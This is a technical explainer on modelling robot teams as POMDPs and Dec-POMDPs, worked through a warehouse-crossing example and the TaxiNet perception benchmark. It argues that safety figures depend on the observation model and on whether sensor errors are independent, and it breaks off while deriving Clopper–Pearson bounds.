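# Modelling robot teams as partially observable Markov decision processes, and what the observation model decides about safety

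## What a POMDP is, and what its observation model says

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must repeatedly choose actions without ever seeing the true state of the world. The agent gets only readings that are noisy or cover only part of what matters. A delivery robot in a warehouse is a typical case. Its wheels slip, its camera sometimes misses another robot, and shelves hide whatever is behind them. A POMDP assigns a probability to each of these mishaps, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected reward under those probabilities.

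*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the framework in control theory. The framework's early uses were mostly outside robotics, and *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) covers quality control, machine maintenance and internal auditing. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the framework into artificial intelligence with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building.

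Safety arguments based on a POMDP depend heavily on its observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each true state. The robot learns about the world only through these readings. If the observation model understates how often the camera misses things, the robot will act too confidently, and a safety calculation that uses the same model will contain the same error.

### When the robot can see everything

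A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition model T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

A policy for an MDP is a table with one action per state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they earn over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.6 of its face value. Kaelbling and colleagues give the discount a concrete reading: the discounted sum equals the expected total reward of a robot whose run stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. The best achievable value V satisfies

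V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

and a computer can find it by starting from V = 0 and applying the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle.

All of this requires the robot to know the state s. If it doesn't, and reacts only to its latest reading, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. When the way out is left in one such corridor and right in another, it will go the wrong way in one of them. This problem is called aliasing, which means that different states produce the same or nearly the same observations. Choosing at random helps a little, because the robot stops going round in circles, but it needs memory to do well.

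### The eight parts of a POMDP

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes the full model as a tuple (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, b₀). *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) illustrates most of these parts with a robot that crosses a square grid without satellite positioning, with two radio-style beacons to help it locate itself.

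| Part | What it is | For the grid robot |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Everything that matters for what happens next | The cell the robot is in |
| A, actions | What the robot can do | Move one cell north, south, east or west |
| O, observations | What the robot can receive at one step | Distance to a beacon, "at the goal", or nothing |
| T(s′ \| s, a), transition model | How actions change the state | "North" reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and drifts to either side with probability 0.1 each |
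| Z(o \| s′, a), observation model | How readings relate to the state reached | One cell from a beacon, the reading is right with probability 0.8; with probability 0.2 it places the robot at the beacon itself |
| R(s, a), reward | What the designer wants | −1 per move, −10 in a hazardous cell, +10 at the goal |
| γ, discount | How much later rewards count | A number below 1 |
| b₀, initial belief | Where things may stand at the start | A probability for each cell |

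Two of these rows need scrutiny when safety is at stake. The reward sets a penalty for entering the hazardous cell, and a robot that maximises expected reward will enter it whenever the benefit of the shortcut outweighs that penalty. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, point out that this is poorly suited to rare but catastrophic violations, and that some researchers therefore limit the probability of a violation separately from the reward.

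The other row is Z. Away from the beacons and the goal, the grid robot receives nothing at all, so most cells are aliases of one another, and what it knows there comes from its own record of moves. Near a beacon it depends on the figures 0.8 and 0.2. In a textbook those are given. For a real detector, somebody has to estimate them from recorded data. (Several robots that each act on their own readings need a further extension, the decentralised POMDP.)

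If the last action doesn't affect the reading, the shorter form Z(o | s) is enough. A reading might also depend on the state the robot has just left. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the standard model can in principle already represent this, because a modeller can always include the previous state in the current one, though this makes S larger.

### From readings to a belief

A robot needs a record of how uncertain it is about its state, not just the single most likely state. Suppose it is almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. It would do better to go and read a sign on the wall than to act as if it were certainly on the fourth. If it tracked only the most likely state, it could not tell that it needed to check.

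So the robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. If the model is right, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning the full history of actions and readings would add nothing about the current state. After each action a and observation o, the robot updates b in two steps.

The first is prediction. The robot pushes its old belief through the dynamics and gets the probabilities it would hold before looking:

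b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The second is reweighting. Bayes' rule gives the probability of s′ after the reading as the probability of the reading in s′, times the predicted probability of s′, divided by the overall probability of the reading:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ_s″ Z(o | s″, a) b̄(s″)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new belief sum to 1.

A four-cell corridor from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. The third cell is the goal, which the robot always recognises, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, but stays put if a wall blocks the move. Prediction gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The robot then does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell and the third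 of the probability assigned to it. Reweighting sets that cell to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.667, giving 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the robot tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it assigns 0.736 to the fourth cell.

The reweighting formula assumes that an observation depends only on the new state and the last action. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the reading given the new state, the action and everything that came before, but the formula uses Z(o | s′, a), which leaves out the past. The assumption implies that, once the states and actions are fixed, an error in one reading makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely.

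Real sensors often violate this assumption. If a smear on the lens hid the other robot a moment ago, it will probably hide it again now. The modeller can fix this by including the smear in the state, with its own probabilities of appearing and going away. The assumption then holds, but the modeller needs a figure for how often lenses get dirty.

### The crossing example

A robot arrives at a warehouse crossing that another robot may occupy. The state is either occupied or clear, each with probability 0.5 at the start, and it does not change between readings. The robot can take a reading from a detector, enter, or stay back. The detector reports "occupied" with probability 0.9 when the crossing is occupied and with probability 0.1 when it is clear. When the crossing is occupied, the detector therefore makes the dangerous error of reporting "clear" with probability 0.1.

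Because nothing changes between readings, the prediction step has no effect on the belief, and only Z alters it. The two middle columns below show the starting probability multiplied by the probability of the readings. Dividing the first column by the sum of the two gives the belief.

| Readings so far | Weight of "occupied" | Weight of "clear" | Belief in "occupied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
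| One "clear" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Two "clear" | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.012 |
| One "clear", one "occupied" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

Each "clear" divides the odds of an occupied crossing by nine, and each "occupied" multiplies them by nine, so one of each cancels out.

Suppose the robot takes up to two readings, enters if both are "clear", and otherwise stays back and ends the attempt. It enters an occupied crossing in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of attempts. It enters in 41% of attempts, so 1.2% of its entries are into an occupied crossing, which matches the belief of 0.012. The two percentages differ by more than a factor of two, so anyone quoting a failure rate has to say whether it is per attempt or per entry.

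The 0.5% figure depends both on the detector being right nine times in ten and on the errors of the two readings being independent when the crossing is occupied. In the opposite extreme, whatever fooled the detector the first time always fools it again. Two "clear" readings in an occupied crossing then have probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the robot enters an occupied crossing in 5% of attempts, ten times as often. A test of single readings would still find 90% accuracy, and the robot would still compute a belief of 0.012 that the crossing is occupied.

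Kaelbling and colleagues say explicitly that belief states match the true probabilities of the states because the robot updates them with correct observation and transition models. Without correct models, a belief is just the output of a formula, and a robot's high confidence is no evidence that it is right.

### Acting on a belief, and paying for information

A POMDP policy maps beliefs to actions. Formally, the belief takes the place of the state, and the problem becomes an MDP again, with a continuous range of beliefs instead of a finite list of states:

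V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief, P(o | b, a) is the denominator from the belief update, and b′ is the belief after the robot takes action a and receives reading o. The observation model determines both how likely each reading is and what the robot will believe after receiving it.

The equation also shows why a robot should sometimes take actions that bring no immediate reward. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe a self-driving car that slows down at an intersection without signals to find out what the pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result. In experiments by Vahs and colleagues, a robot that does not know where it is finds out by bumping into walls. They argue that any robot that has to reach a goal and avoid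 hazards must act to gather information, because while its uncertainty is too large, it can neither certify that it has arrived nor guarantee that it will stay safe. A POMDP needs no special category for these actions, because V(b) puts an action's effects on the world and the information it provides on the same scale.

Kaelbling and colleagues use the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 each time it listens before choosing. Applied to the crossing, these payoffs become 10 for getting across, −100 for entering while it is occupied, and −1 per reading. Staying back gives 0, and there is no discount.

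- Entering straight away is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.
- After one "clear", entering is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is still worse than staying back. A single reading is therefore a waste of 1 point, since the robot would stay back whatever it heard.
- A second reading after a first "clear" is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 6.1.
- The plan of two readings is worth −1 + 0.5 × 6.1 = 2.05 from the start.

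A robot must plan at least two readings ahead to find that taking them is worthwhile; if it planned only one ahead, it would take none. A third reading is not worth taking, because after two "clear" results, entering at once is worth about 8.7, and reading again first lowers that to about 8.5. These results all depend on the detector's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a worse detector, the robot should take more readings.

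### Finite-state controllers

A robot does not have to compute beliefs while it runs. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes, each of which names an action and, for each observation, the next node. The crossing rule needs four nodes:

1. Take a reading. On "clear" go to node 2, on "occupied" go to node 4.
2. Take a reading. On "clear" go to node 3, on "occupied" go to node 4.
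3. Enter.
4. Stay back.

It contains no probabilities. Somebody used them during design to decide that two "clear" readings were enough, and that decision stays the same whatever later happens to the detector.

The tiger problem shows how much can depend on the observation model. When listening is right with probability 0.85, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best controller listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. When listening is right with probability 0.65, the best controller waits for a lead of five. If the controller designed for 0.85 accuracy is used where accuracy is only 0.65, it still opens a door at a lead of two, as designed, but the chance that the tiger is behind that door is about 22% instead of 3%.

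(The same counting rule would suit the crossing, too. A robot that reads until one answer leads by two gets to enter in 50% of attempts instead of 41%, and enters an occupied crossing in 0.6% of them instead of 0.5%. The simpler rule, with its 0.5%, is the one to keep in mind.)

Another weakness of controllers is that they may not define a response to every observation. Kraske and colleagues define the next node only for observations that can occur under the nominal model, the single model the policy was designed for, on the grounds that designers and many solvers specify nothing for the rest. The four-node controller, for example, has arrows only for "clear" and "occupied". If the detector returns a blank frame, the controller has no arrow to follow, and the surrounding software determines what the robot does next.

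A finite controller is not always enough. Kaelbling and colleagues mention problems with only two states in which optimal behaviour requires counting without limit. There is also no general formula that bounds the size of the best finite controller in advance.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A plan for a fixed number of steps can be drawn as a tree. The root is the first action, and each possible reading leads along a branch to the next action. With the two readings of the crossing, a four-step tree has 15 nodes. Each node can hold any of three actions, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible trees. Adding a fifth step raises the number to over 600 trillion.

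Some algorithms avoid listing them all, but they cannot avoid the growth in general. An MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than NP-complete problems. Planning for a robot with no sensor is easier, only NP-complete, because the plan is a list of actions with no branches. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even unlimited computation beforehand would most likely not make it possible to run the optimal policy efficiently. Considering only small policies makes the problem somewhat easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* still places the search for the best one in NP^PP, a class that nobody expects to solve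 efficiently.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, as Kraske and colleagues note. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given expected reward, or whether some policy avoids a set of bad states with a given probability.

Discounting gets around the first of these if an approximate answer is enough. If one more step of planning changes the value by at most ε at every belief, then, as Lauri and colleagues explain, the value is within γε / (1 − γ) of the infinite-horizon optimum. For γ = 0.95, that is 19ε. A planner can keep adding steps until this bound is small enough. A sensible engineer would not rely on this for safety, though, because a collision in an hour is as bad as one now, so the probability of a collision is not discounted.

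In practice, robot builders approximate, using solvers from a few families. Exact offline solvers use a result that Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. The value of any one plan is a straight-line function of the belief, so the best value at each belief is given by the highest line there. An exact solver stores only the lines that are highest for some belief, which works up to a few dozen states. Point-based solvers keep lines only for a sample of beliefs that the robot might plausibly reach. Kurniawati dates the breakthrough for robotics to a solver of this kind that handled 870 states when most benchmark problems had fewer than 30. Online solvers build a tree of possible futures from the current belief, take the most promising action, read the sensors and repeat. This suits large problems but produces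 no complete policy to inspect beforehand. Controller-based solvers search directly for a good finite-state controller, which *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows to be hard in the worst case even over a limited number of steps.

Finite-state controllers make a policy much easier to check. Once the controller is fixed, the robot and its surroundings form an ordinary Markov chain, with one state for each pair of a true state and a memory node. Kraske and colleagues evaluate policies this way because simulation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the runs. For the crossing, two true states and four nodes give the chain eight states. The probability of reaching the pair "occupied" and "enter" is 0.5%, as before, and the only sensor data in the calculation are the two error rates in Z.

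## Writing a robot team down as a decision process

So far, the crossing example has had one decision-maker, and the robot that may be in the way is only part of the state. A warehouse usually has a fleet, which can be modelled in three ways, depending on whether one computer chooses for all the robots or each robot chooses for itself, and whether they all share a goal.

| Model | Who chooses | On what information | Reward | What counts as a solution |
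|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central POMDP | One planner | Every robot's observations | One for the team | The best policy for the whole team |
| Dec-POMDP | Each robot | Its own actions and observations | One for the team | The policies, one per robot, that together earn the most |
| Partially observable stochastic game | Each robot | Its own actions and observations | One per robot | Usually an equilibrium, where no robot gains by changing its policy alone |

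A central POMDP fits when every robot's observations reach one computer before the next actions are due. The fleet can then be treated as one large robot whose action and observation are each a list with one entry per robot. All of the single-robot theory applies, including the belief. In principle no other arrangement can do better, because no other planner has more information. The drawback is the model's size, since five robots with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions at every step.

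The central model also assumes that the network never loses or delays messages. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, mentions a tractable algorithm for agents that share their information at every step, even if it arrives one step late. For agents that share only every K steps, the paper cites an algorithm whose state space grows doubly exponentially with K.

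A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, fits when each robot has to act on its own observations, for example when the robots are out of radio range. It also suits a designer who does not want a dropped connection to leave a robot without a policy. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) point out that cooperative agents can usually share everything before the run starts. The designer computes all the policies together, and the robots carry them out separately.

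If two delivery firms share an aisle and each cares only about its own delays, a common reward does not represent their goals accurately. A partially observable stochastic game instead gives each robot its own reward, which a fleet with one owner rarely needs. One firm's safety claim based on an equilibrium of this game holds only if the other firm's robots follow their equilibrium policies, which the first firm may have no way to check.

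### The joint observation model

Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2014), in *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty*, define a Dec-POMDP by a set of robots, a set of states with a starting distribution, actions and observations for each robot, a transition model, a shared reward, a number of steps and an observation model. If a is the list of everyone's actions and s′ the state they lead to, the observation model is

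Z(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′)

This is the probability that robot 1 receives o₁, robot 2 receives o₂ and so on, all at the same step. The error rates of the individual sensors do not determine this joint probability.

A team version of the crossing shows why. Two robots carrying a long load together reach the crossing, which a third robot occupies with probability 0.5. Each of the two takes one reading with its own detector, which errs with probability 0.1, then pushes forward or stays back without knowing the other's reading. The load moves only if both push; otherwise nothing happens. The payoffs for crossing are still 10 and −100.

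Suppose each robot pushes only after its own detector reads "clear". If the detectors err independently, both detectors miss an occupied crossing with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the load enters an occupied crossing in 0.5% of attempts. A single robot that takes two readings has the same failure rate.

This calculation factors the joint model into one sensor model per robot:

Z(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) = Z₁(o₁ | a, s′) × … × Zₙ(oₙ | a, s′)

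For five robots with ten possible readings each, factoring cuts the number of probabilities needed for each state and joint action from 99,999 to 45. It also lets an engineer test each sensor separately. But it assumes that, given the state and the joint action, an error by one robot does not change the probability of an error by another.

Sunlight can break this assumption. Suppose a low sun shines into the crossing for a fifth of the working day, and each detector then misses an occupied crossing with probability 0.3. The rest of the time it misses with probability 0.05. Each detector still misses 10% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05), so testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem. But both miss together with probability 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, twice the 0.01 given by the factored model, and the load now enters an occupied crossing in 1% of attempts.

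Shared maps and software have the same effect and are harder to notice. If all the robots locate themselves on one map and somebody has moved a shelf since it was made, they will all be wrong about the same aisle. If they all run the same perception network, an object it fails to recognise from one camera will probably be missed from the next camera too. If the two detectors always err together, the failure rate is 5% again, as with one robot's fully dependent readings.

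The modeller can restore the factoring by adding the common cause to the state, as with the smeared lens. Given the state of the crossing and whether the sun is low, the detectors err independently again. The modeller must then estimate how often the sun is low and how much worse the detectors perform when it is, which requires simultaneous recordings from both robots.

Goldman and Zilberstein use a stricter definition of independence, which splits the state into one part per robot and requires each robot's reading to depend only on its own part and its own action. Two rovers with flashlights violate this, because one rover's light changes what the other sees. The product formula can still hold for them, since it lets every reading depend on all the robots' actions. Goldman and Zilberstein also exclude features like the weather, which all the robots can observe and none can influence, so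 their analysis doesn't cover changing light unless the time alone determines it.

### What a robot has to know about its teammates

In a POMDP, the belief over states is all a robot needs. In a Dec-POMDP it is not enough. Suppose robot 1 has read "clear" at the crossing, so its belief in "occupied" is 0.1, and the detectors err independently. Staying back is worth 0. The value of pushing depends on robot 2:

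- If robot 2 pushes only after "clear", pushing is worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1.
- If robot 2 pushes whatever it reads, pushing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

Robot 1 has the same belief about the crossing in both cases, but it should push in the first, where robot 2's detector acts as a second check on the load, and stay back in the second.

Robot 1 therefore needs a probability for each combination of a true state s and a history h₂ of what robot 2 has done and seen. If robot 1 knows robot 2's policy π₂, the update is

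b′(s′, h₂′) ∝ Z(o₁, o₂ | a, s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s, h₂)

Here a combines robot 1's action with robot 2's action π₂(h₂), h₂′ is h₂ extended by π₂(h₂) and the reading o₂, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to sum to 1. Each robot's update uses the full joint observation model. Robot 1's update can therefore be wrong even if its model of its own detector is perfect, because it may have a wrong model of robot 2's detector or misjudge how often the two detectors fail together.

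The update is impossible without robot 2's policy. As Amato and colleagues explain, one robot's history is not usually enough to estimate the whole state, because the state depends on what every robot does. Even with the policy, the list of possible histories soon gets too long. If robot 2 receives one of two readings at each step, it has over a million possible histories after 20 steps. In practice, a planner does this work in advance and gives each robot a tree or a finite-state controller to follow.

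Goldman and Zilberstein prove an exception for robots that move and observe independently, in the strict sense they define, and whose observations together always reveal the full state. Each of these robots needs only its latest observation and the time to act optimally. They conjecture that if the observations depend on each other, or don't together reveal the full state, a robot's best policy depends on its entire sequence of observations.

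### Why exact planning is out of reach

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right. No fast algorithm can exist for a NEXP-complete problem, because P and NEXP are provably different, whereas one is very unlikely but not ruled out for a PSPACE-complete problem such as planning in a POMDP. Without the limit on steps, planning for a Dec-POMDP is undecidable, as it is for a single robot in a POMDP.

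The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the task, each agent observes the location of one square and must choose a tile for it. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the two can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire board. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

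In this construction, the two agents' observations together determine the state exactly. The difficulty comes from dividing that information between the agents, not from noise, so better sensors would not remove it.

The number of possible plans becomes unmanageable even for small teams. One robot at the crossing has 14 million possible four-step plans, so two robots have about 200 trillion pairs of plans. Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not help in general, because approximation stays in the same complexity class, according to a proof cited by Goldman and Zilberstein.

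Checking a joint policy is much easier than finding one. Fixed finite-state controllers turn the team and its surroundings into a Markov chain, as they do for one robot. An engineer can use any heuristic to find the controllers and still compute their failure probability exactly, at least for a small team. With four nodes in each robot's controller, the chain for a team of five has 1,024 states for each true state.

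Stronger assumptions also make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem drops to NP-complete under the conditions where each robot needs only its latest observation. If the team also has a single goal and every action costs the same, each robot can plan its own part alone, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Modellers therefore have a reason to assume that observations are independent even when nobody has checked, and any safety claim they then make from the model depends on that assumption.

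### Messages between robots

A Dec-POMDP can represent communication without extra components. Sending a message is an action, and receiving one is an observation. The reward includes a penalty for sending, and the observation model includes the probability that a message is lost and the robot receives nothing. To represent delay, the modeller includes messages still in transit in the state.

Goldman and Zilberstein model communication separately, with a set of messages, a penalty for sending each one, and a penalty-free null message for an agent that has nothing to send. If no message carried a penalty and messages always revealed the full state, the team should exchange them constantly, and the problem would reduce to an ordinary MDP. When messages do carry a penalty, each agent also needs a policy for when to send them. Communication can improve the team's performance, but it does not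 lower the worst-case complexity of any problem class they study.

Message loss can matter for safety even when every message that arrives is true. In the earlier example, robot 1 has read "clear", and it now hears nothing from robot 2. To save radio traffic, robot 2 sends a warning only when it reads "occupied", and the link loses one message in five. Over a perfect link, silence would mean that robot 2 had also read "clear", and robot 1's belief in "occupied" would fall from 0.1 to 0.012. Over the real link, robot 1 hears nothing with probability 0.92 when the crossing is clear and 0.28 when it is occupied, so its belief should fall only to 0.033. If the designer leaves message loss out of the model, robot 1 will underestimate the probability that the crossing is occupied by a factor of 2.7.

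It would be safer for robot 2 to send "clear" and for robot 1 to stay back unless it receives that message. A lost message then causes a delay instead of a collision. The model must still include the link's loss rate to predict how often the team will get across.

### Macro-actions

In a Dec-POMDP, all the robots choose an action at the same time, and each action lasts one step. Real robots run controllers such as "go to depot 1", which take varying amounts of time. A macro-action is such a controller treated as a single choice. It has three parts: a rule for when a robot may start it, a policy for the small actions inside it, and a rule for when it ends. The planner chooses only the next macro-action, so its plans have far fewer steps.

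In 2014, Amato and colleagues used macro-actions to control a team of iRobot Creates, small wheeled robots, in a mock warehouse. The robots had to fetch boxes from two depots without knowing which boxes were where, and a large box needed two robots. The three-robot version had 1,259,712,000 states, several orders of magnitude more than Dec-POMDP solvers could usually handle. To make the problem manageable, the planner kept only a limited number of policy trees at each stage, so it could not guarantee the best policy.

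The experiment had three versions. In one, two robots could not communicate, and the planner sent one to each depot. The robot that found a large box waited there until the other had delivered a small box, come back and noticed it. In another, robots within about a metre of each other could send two signals with no preset meaning, and the planner made signal 1 a request for help in depot 1. In the last, a robot could call for help by switching on a red or blue light in a depot.

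These runs showed that one general planner could produce sensible teamwork under different conditions, but they are weak evidence about safety. The designers assumed that each robot could observe its own location, see any other robot within about a metre and recognise the nearest box in a depot. They simulated the lights in software, and they described the runs with video frames rather than failure rates.

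Because macro-actions differ in length, the robots also finish them at different times. Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues (2015) built a model for this, the decentralised partially observable semi-Markov decision process (Dec-POSMDP), in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions*. "Semi-Markov" means that one choice may last a variable amount of time.

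Their method also constructs the macro-actions automatically from a network of small feedback controllers. Each controller steers the robot's belief, represented as a bell curve, towards a target belief. The method uses the network to compute in advance how likely a macro-action is to succeed, how long it will take and what reward it will earn. The team-level planner uses these figures.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this in a simulated delivery task with two quadcopters and a truck. Large packages needed both quadcopters, and the quadcopters had to hand packages for one destination over to the truck because the airspace there was closed to them. After 1,000 iterations, the researchers' search, which keeps the choices that the best policies so far have in common, found a policy worth 4.528, compared with 2.068 for plain random search. In 250 simulated runs, the policy from random search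 almost never delivered more than two packages, while the policy from the researchers' search sometimes delivered nine. Nobody knows how close 4.528 is to the best possible value, because there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ possible policies, too many to try them all.

The sensors' noise model is now two levels below the team's plan. It determines how precisely each small controller can estimate the robot's position, and therefore the computed chance of breaking a constraint, such as by hitting an obstacle. If the real sensors are noisier than the model, the planner will probably receive success rates that are too high, and it cannot detect the error.

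### Learning in a simulator

Centralised training with decentralised execution uses reinforcement learning to learn the policies by trial and error, usually in a simulator. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state because the simulator has it. During execution, each robot's policy receives only that robot's observations.

QMIX is a common algorithm of this kind. It learns a value Qᵢ for each robot's actions, based on that robot's observations, and combines the values with a function f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s) that never decreases when one of the Qᵢ rises. The combined value is therefore highest when each robot picks the action with its own highest value, so the robots don't need to communicate to choose their actions.

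Yano, Shibata and colleagues (2025), in *ICCO*, build on QMIX to control robots through instructions in ordinary language, such as "Go right". A language model turns the instruction into waypoints. A coordinator combines these with the global state and broadcasts a separate signal to each robot, which then acts on the signal and its own observations. (Execution is thus only partly decentralised.)

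In Yano and colleagues' simulated task, three robots collect resources on a field of 6.5 by 6.5 metres and keep an invader away from their home base. Over 20 trials, ICCO averaged 10.5 interceptions, compared with 6.8 for a version of QMIX that relied on a detailed prompt to the language model instead of a coordinator. ICCO also delivered more resources, 3.7 compared with 3.0, but each method's results varied by more than that difference. The researchers then demonstrated the policies on four-legged Unitree Go1 robots with grippers.

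Yano and colleagues formulate the problem as a Dec-POMDP and list its parts: the states, the robots, their actions, the transition probabilities, the reward, a set of possible observations for each robot and the discount factor. The list has no observation model, so it doesn't specify how likely each observation is in a given state.

In the simulation, a robot observes other robots, resources, the invader and the home base only within 0.65 metres, a range that covers about 3% of the field. Yano and colleagues describe no sensor noise or missed detections. In the demonstration with real robots, a motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the demonstration did not test the robots' own sensors either.

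Omitting Z from the published model does little harm to a comparison of learning methods, because all the methods run in the same simulator and a learning algorithm needs only samples of observations, not their probabilities. The omission is a serious gap in a safety argument, however. Without Z, nobody can use the model to compute a belief or a failure probability, compare its error rates with recordings from a real sensor, or tell whether the robots' errors are independent.

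The simulator's assumptions also shape the policy. Suppose a single robot learns to handle the original crossing in a simulator where the detector never errs. A "clear" reading is always right there, and the robot loses a point for taking a second reading that adds no information, so it learns to enter after one "clear" reading. With a real detector that misses one time in ten, the robot enters an occupied crossing in 5% of attempts, ten times as often as under the two-reading rule, although it never did so in training.

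Yano and colleagues expect that policies trained in simulation may do worse in the real world on more complex tasks, and they suggest randomly varying the simulator during training. Anyone who varies the sensor readings must choose which errors to include and how often they occur, and so still has to write down an observation model.

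## Estimating the observation model and bounding its error

The crossing example has so far assumed a detector that errs one time in ten. For a real robot, engineers have to estimate the error rate from a limited number of recordings, made on particular days and in particular places. The usual method is to run the robot's neural network on labelled images from its camera, count how often it gives each answer in each true state, and use the frequencies as Z(o | s).

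### From a camera to a table

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour picture and estimates the plane's distance from the line in metres and its heading angle in degrees. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled the camera and the network as a table of probabilities.

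In a state s, the camera takes a picture that depends on the light, the weather and much else, and the network turns that picture into an answer o. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible picture, so the table gives only Z(o | s), the probability of the answer o in state s, averaged over the pictures the camera might take. The engineer can estimate these probabilities by running the network, whatever its size, without looking inside it.

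The answers must come from a short list, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the range of positions, 8 metres to either side of the line, into five classes: far left, left, centre, right and far right. They divided the range of headings, 35 degrees to either side, into left, straight and right, which gives 15 states in total. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the same benchmark but adds a 16th state for a plane that has gone outside these limits.

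The researchers then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted the answers. A table of such counts is a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the estimate of Z. For the heading, the result is:

| True heading | Images | Answer "straight" | Answer "left" | Answer "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
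| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network classifies the heading correctly in 70% of all images, but its accuracy is 96% when the plane points left and only 52% when it points right. In 11% of the right-pointing images, it outputs "left". This error is dangerous because, if the network also places the plane on the centre line, the controller turns right, and in the researchers' simple model of the plane's motion, the heading then immediately exceeds the 35-degree limit. The position table also shows that when the plane is far left, the network outputs "centre" in 38% of images.

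### What the table leaves out

All positions within a class share one set of error rates, even if the network does much better at one end of the class than at the other. The table also averages over everything in the picture that the state leaves out, such as light and weather.

Păsăreanu and colleagues made separate tables for position and heading. They treated the two errors as independent to keep the model small, but this assumption fails if glare spoils both estimates at once. They point out that a single table for the pair would be more precise, though it would spread the same images over many more entries.

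The table also omits the order of the images, so a thousand errors scattered over time produce the same table as a thousand errors from one afternoon. This is acceptable under the assumptions Păsăreanu and colleagues state, that the distribution of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent draws from it.

### Putting intervals around the counts

Even if those assumptions hold, the frequencies are only estimates. An interval observation model replaces each frequency with a lower and an upper bound. Scarbro and Mangal construct these bounds in three steps.

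**Count.** For each true state s, let n be the number of labelled images and k the number for which the network answered o.

**Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each entry.** The lower bound is the error rate at which a count of k or more would be a rare event, and the upper bound is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would be equally rare. For a 95% interval, "rare" means a probability of 2.5%. In general, with a probability α of missing the true value, the bounds are

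Z⁻(o | s) = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺(o | s) = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

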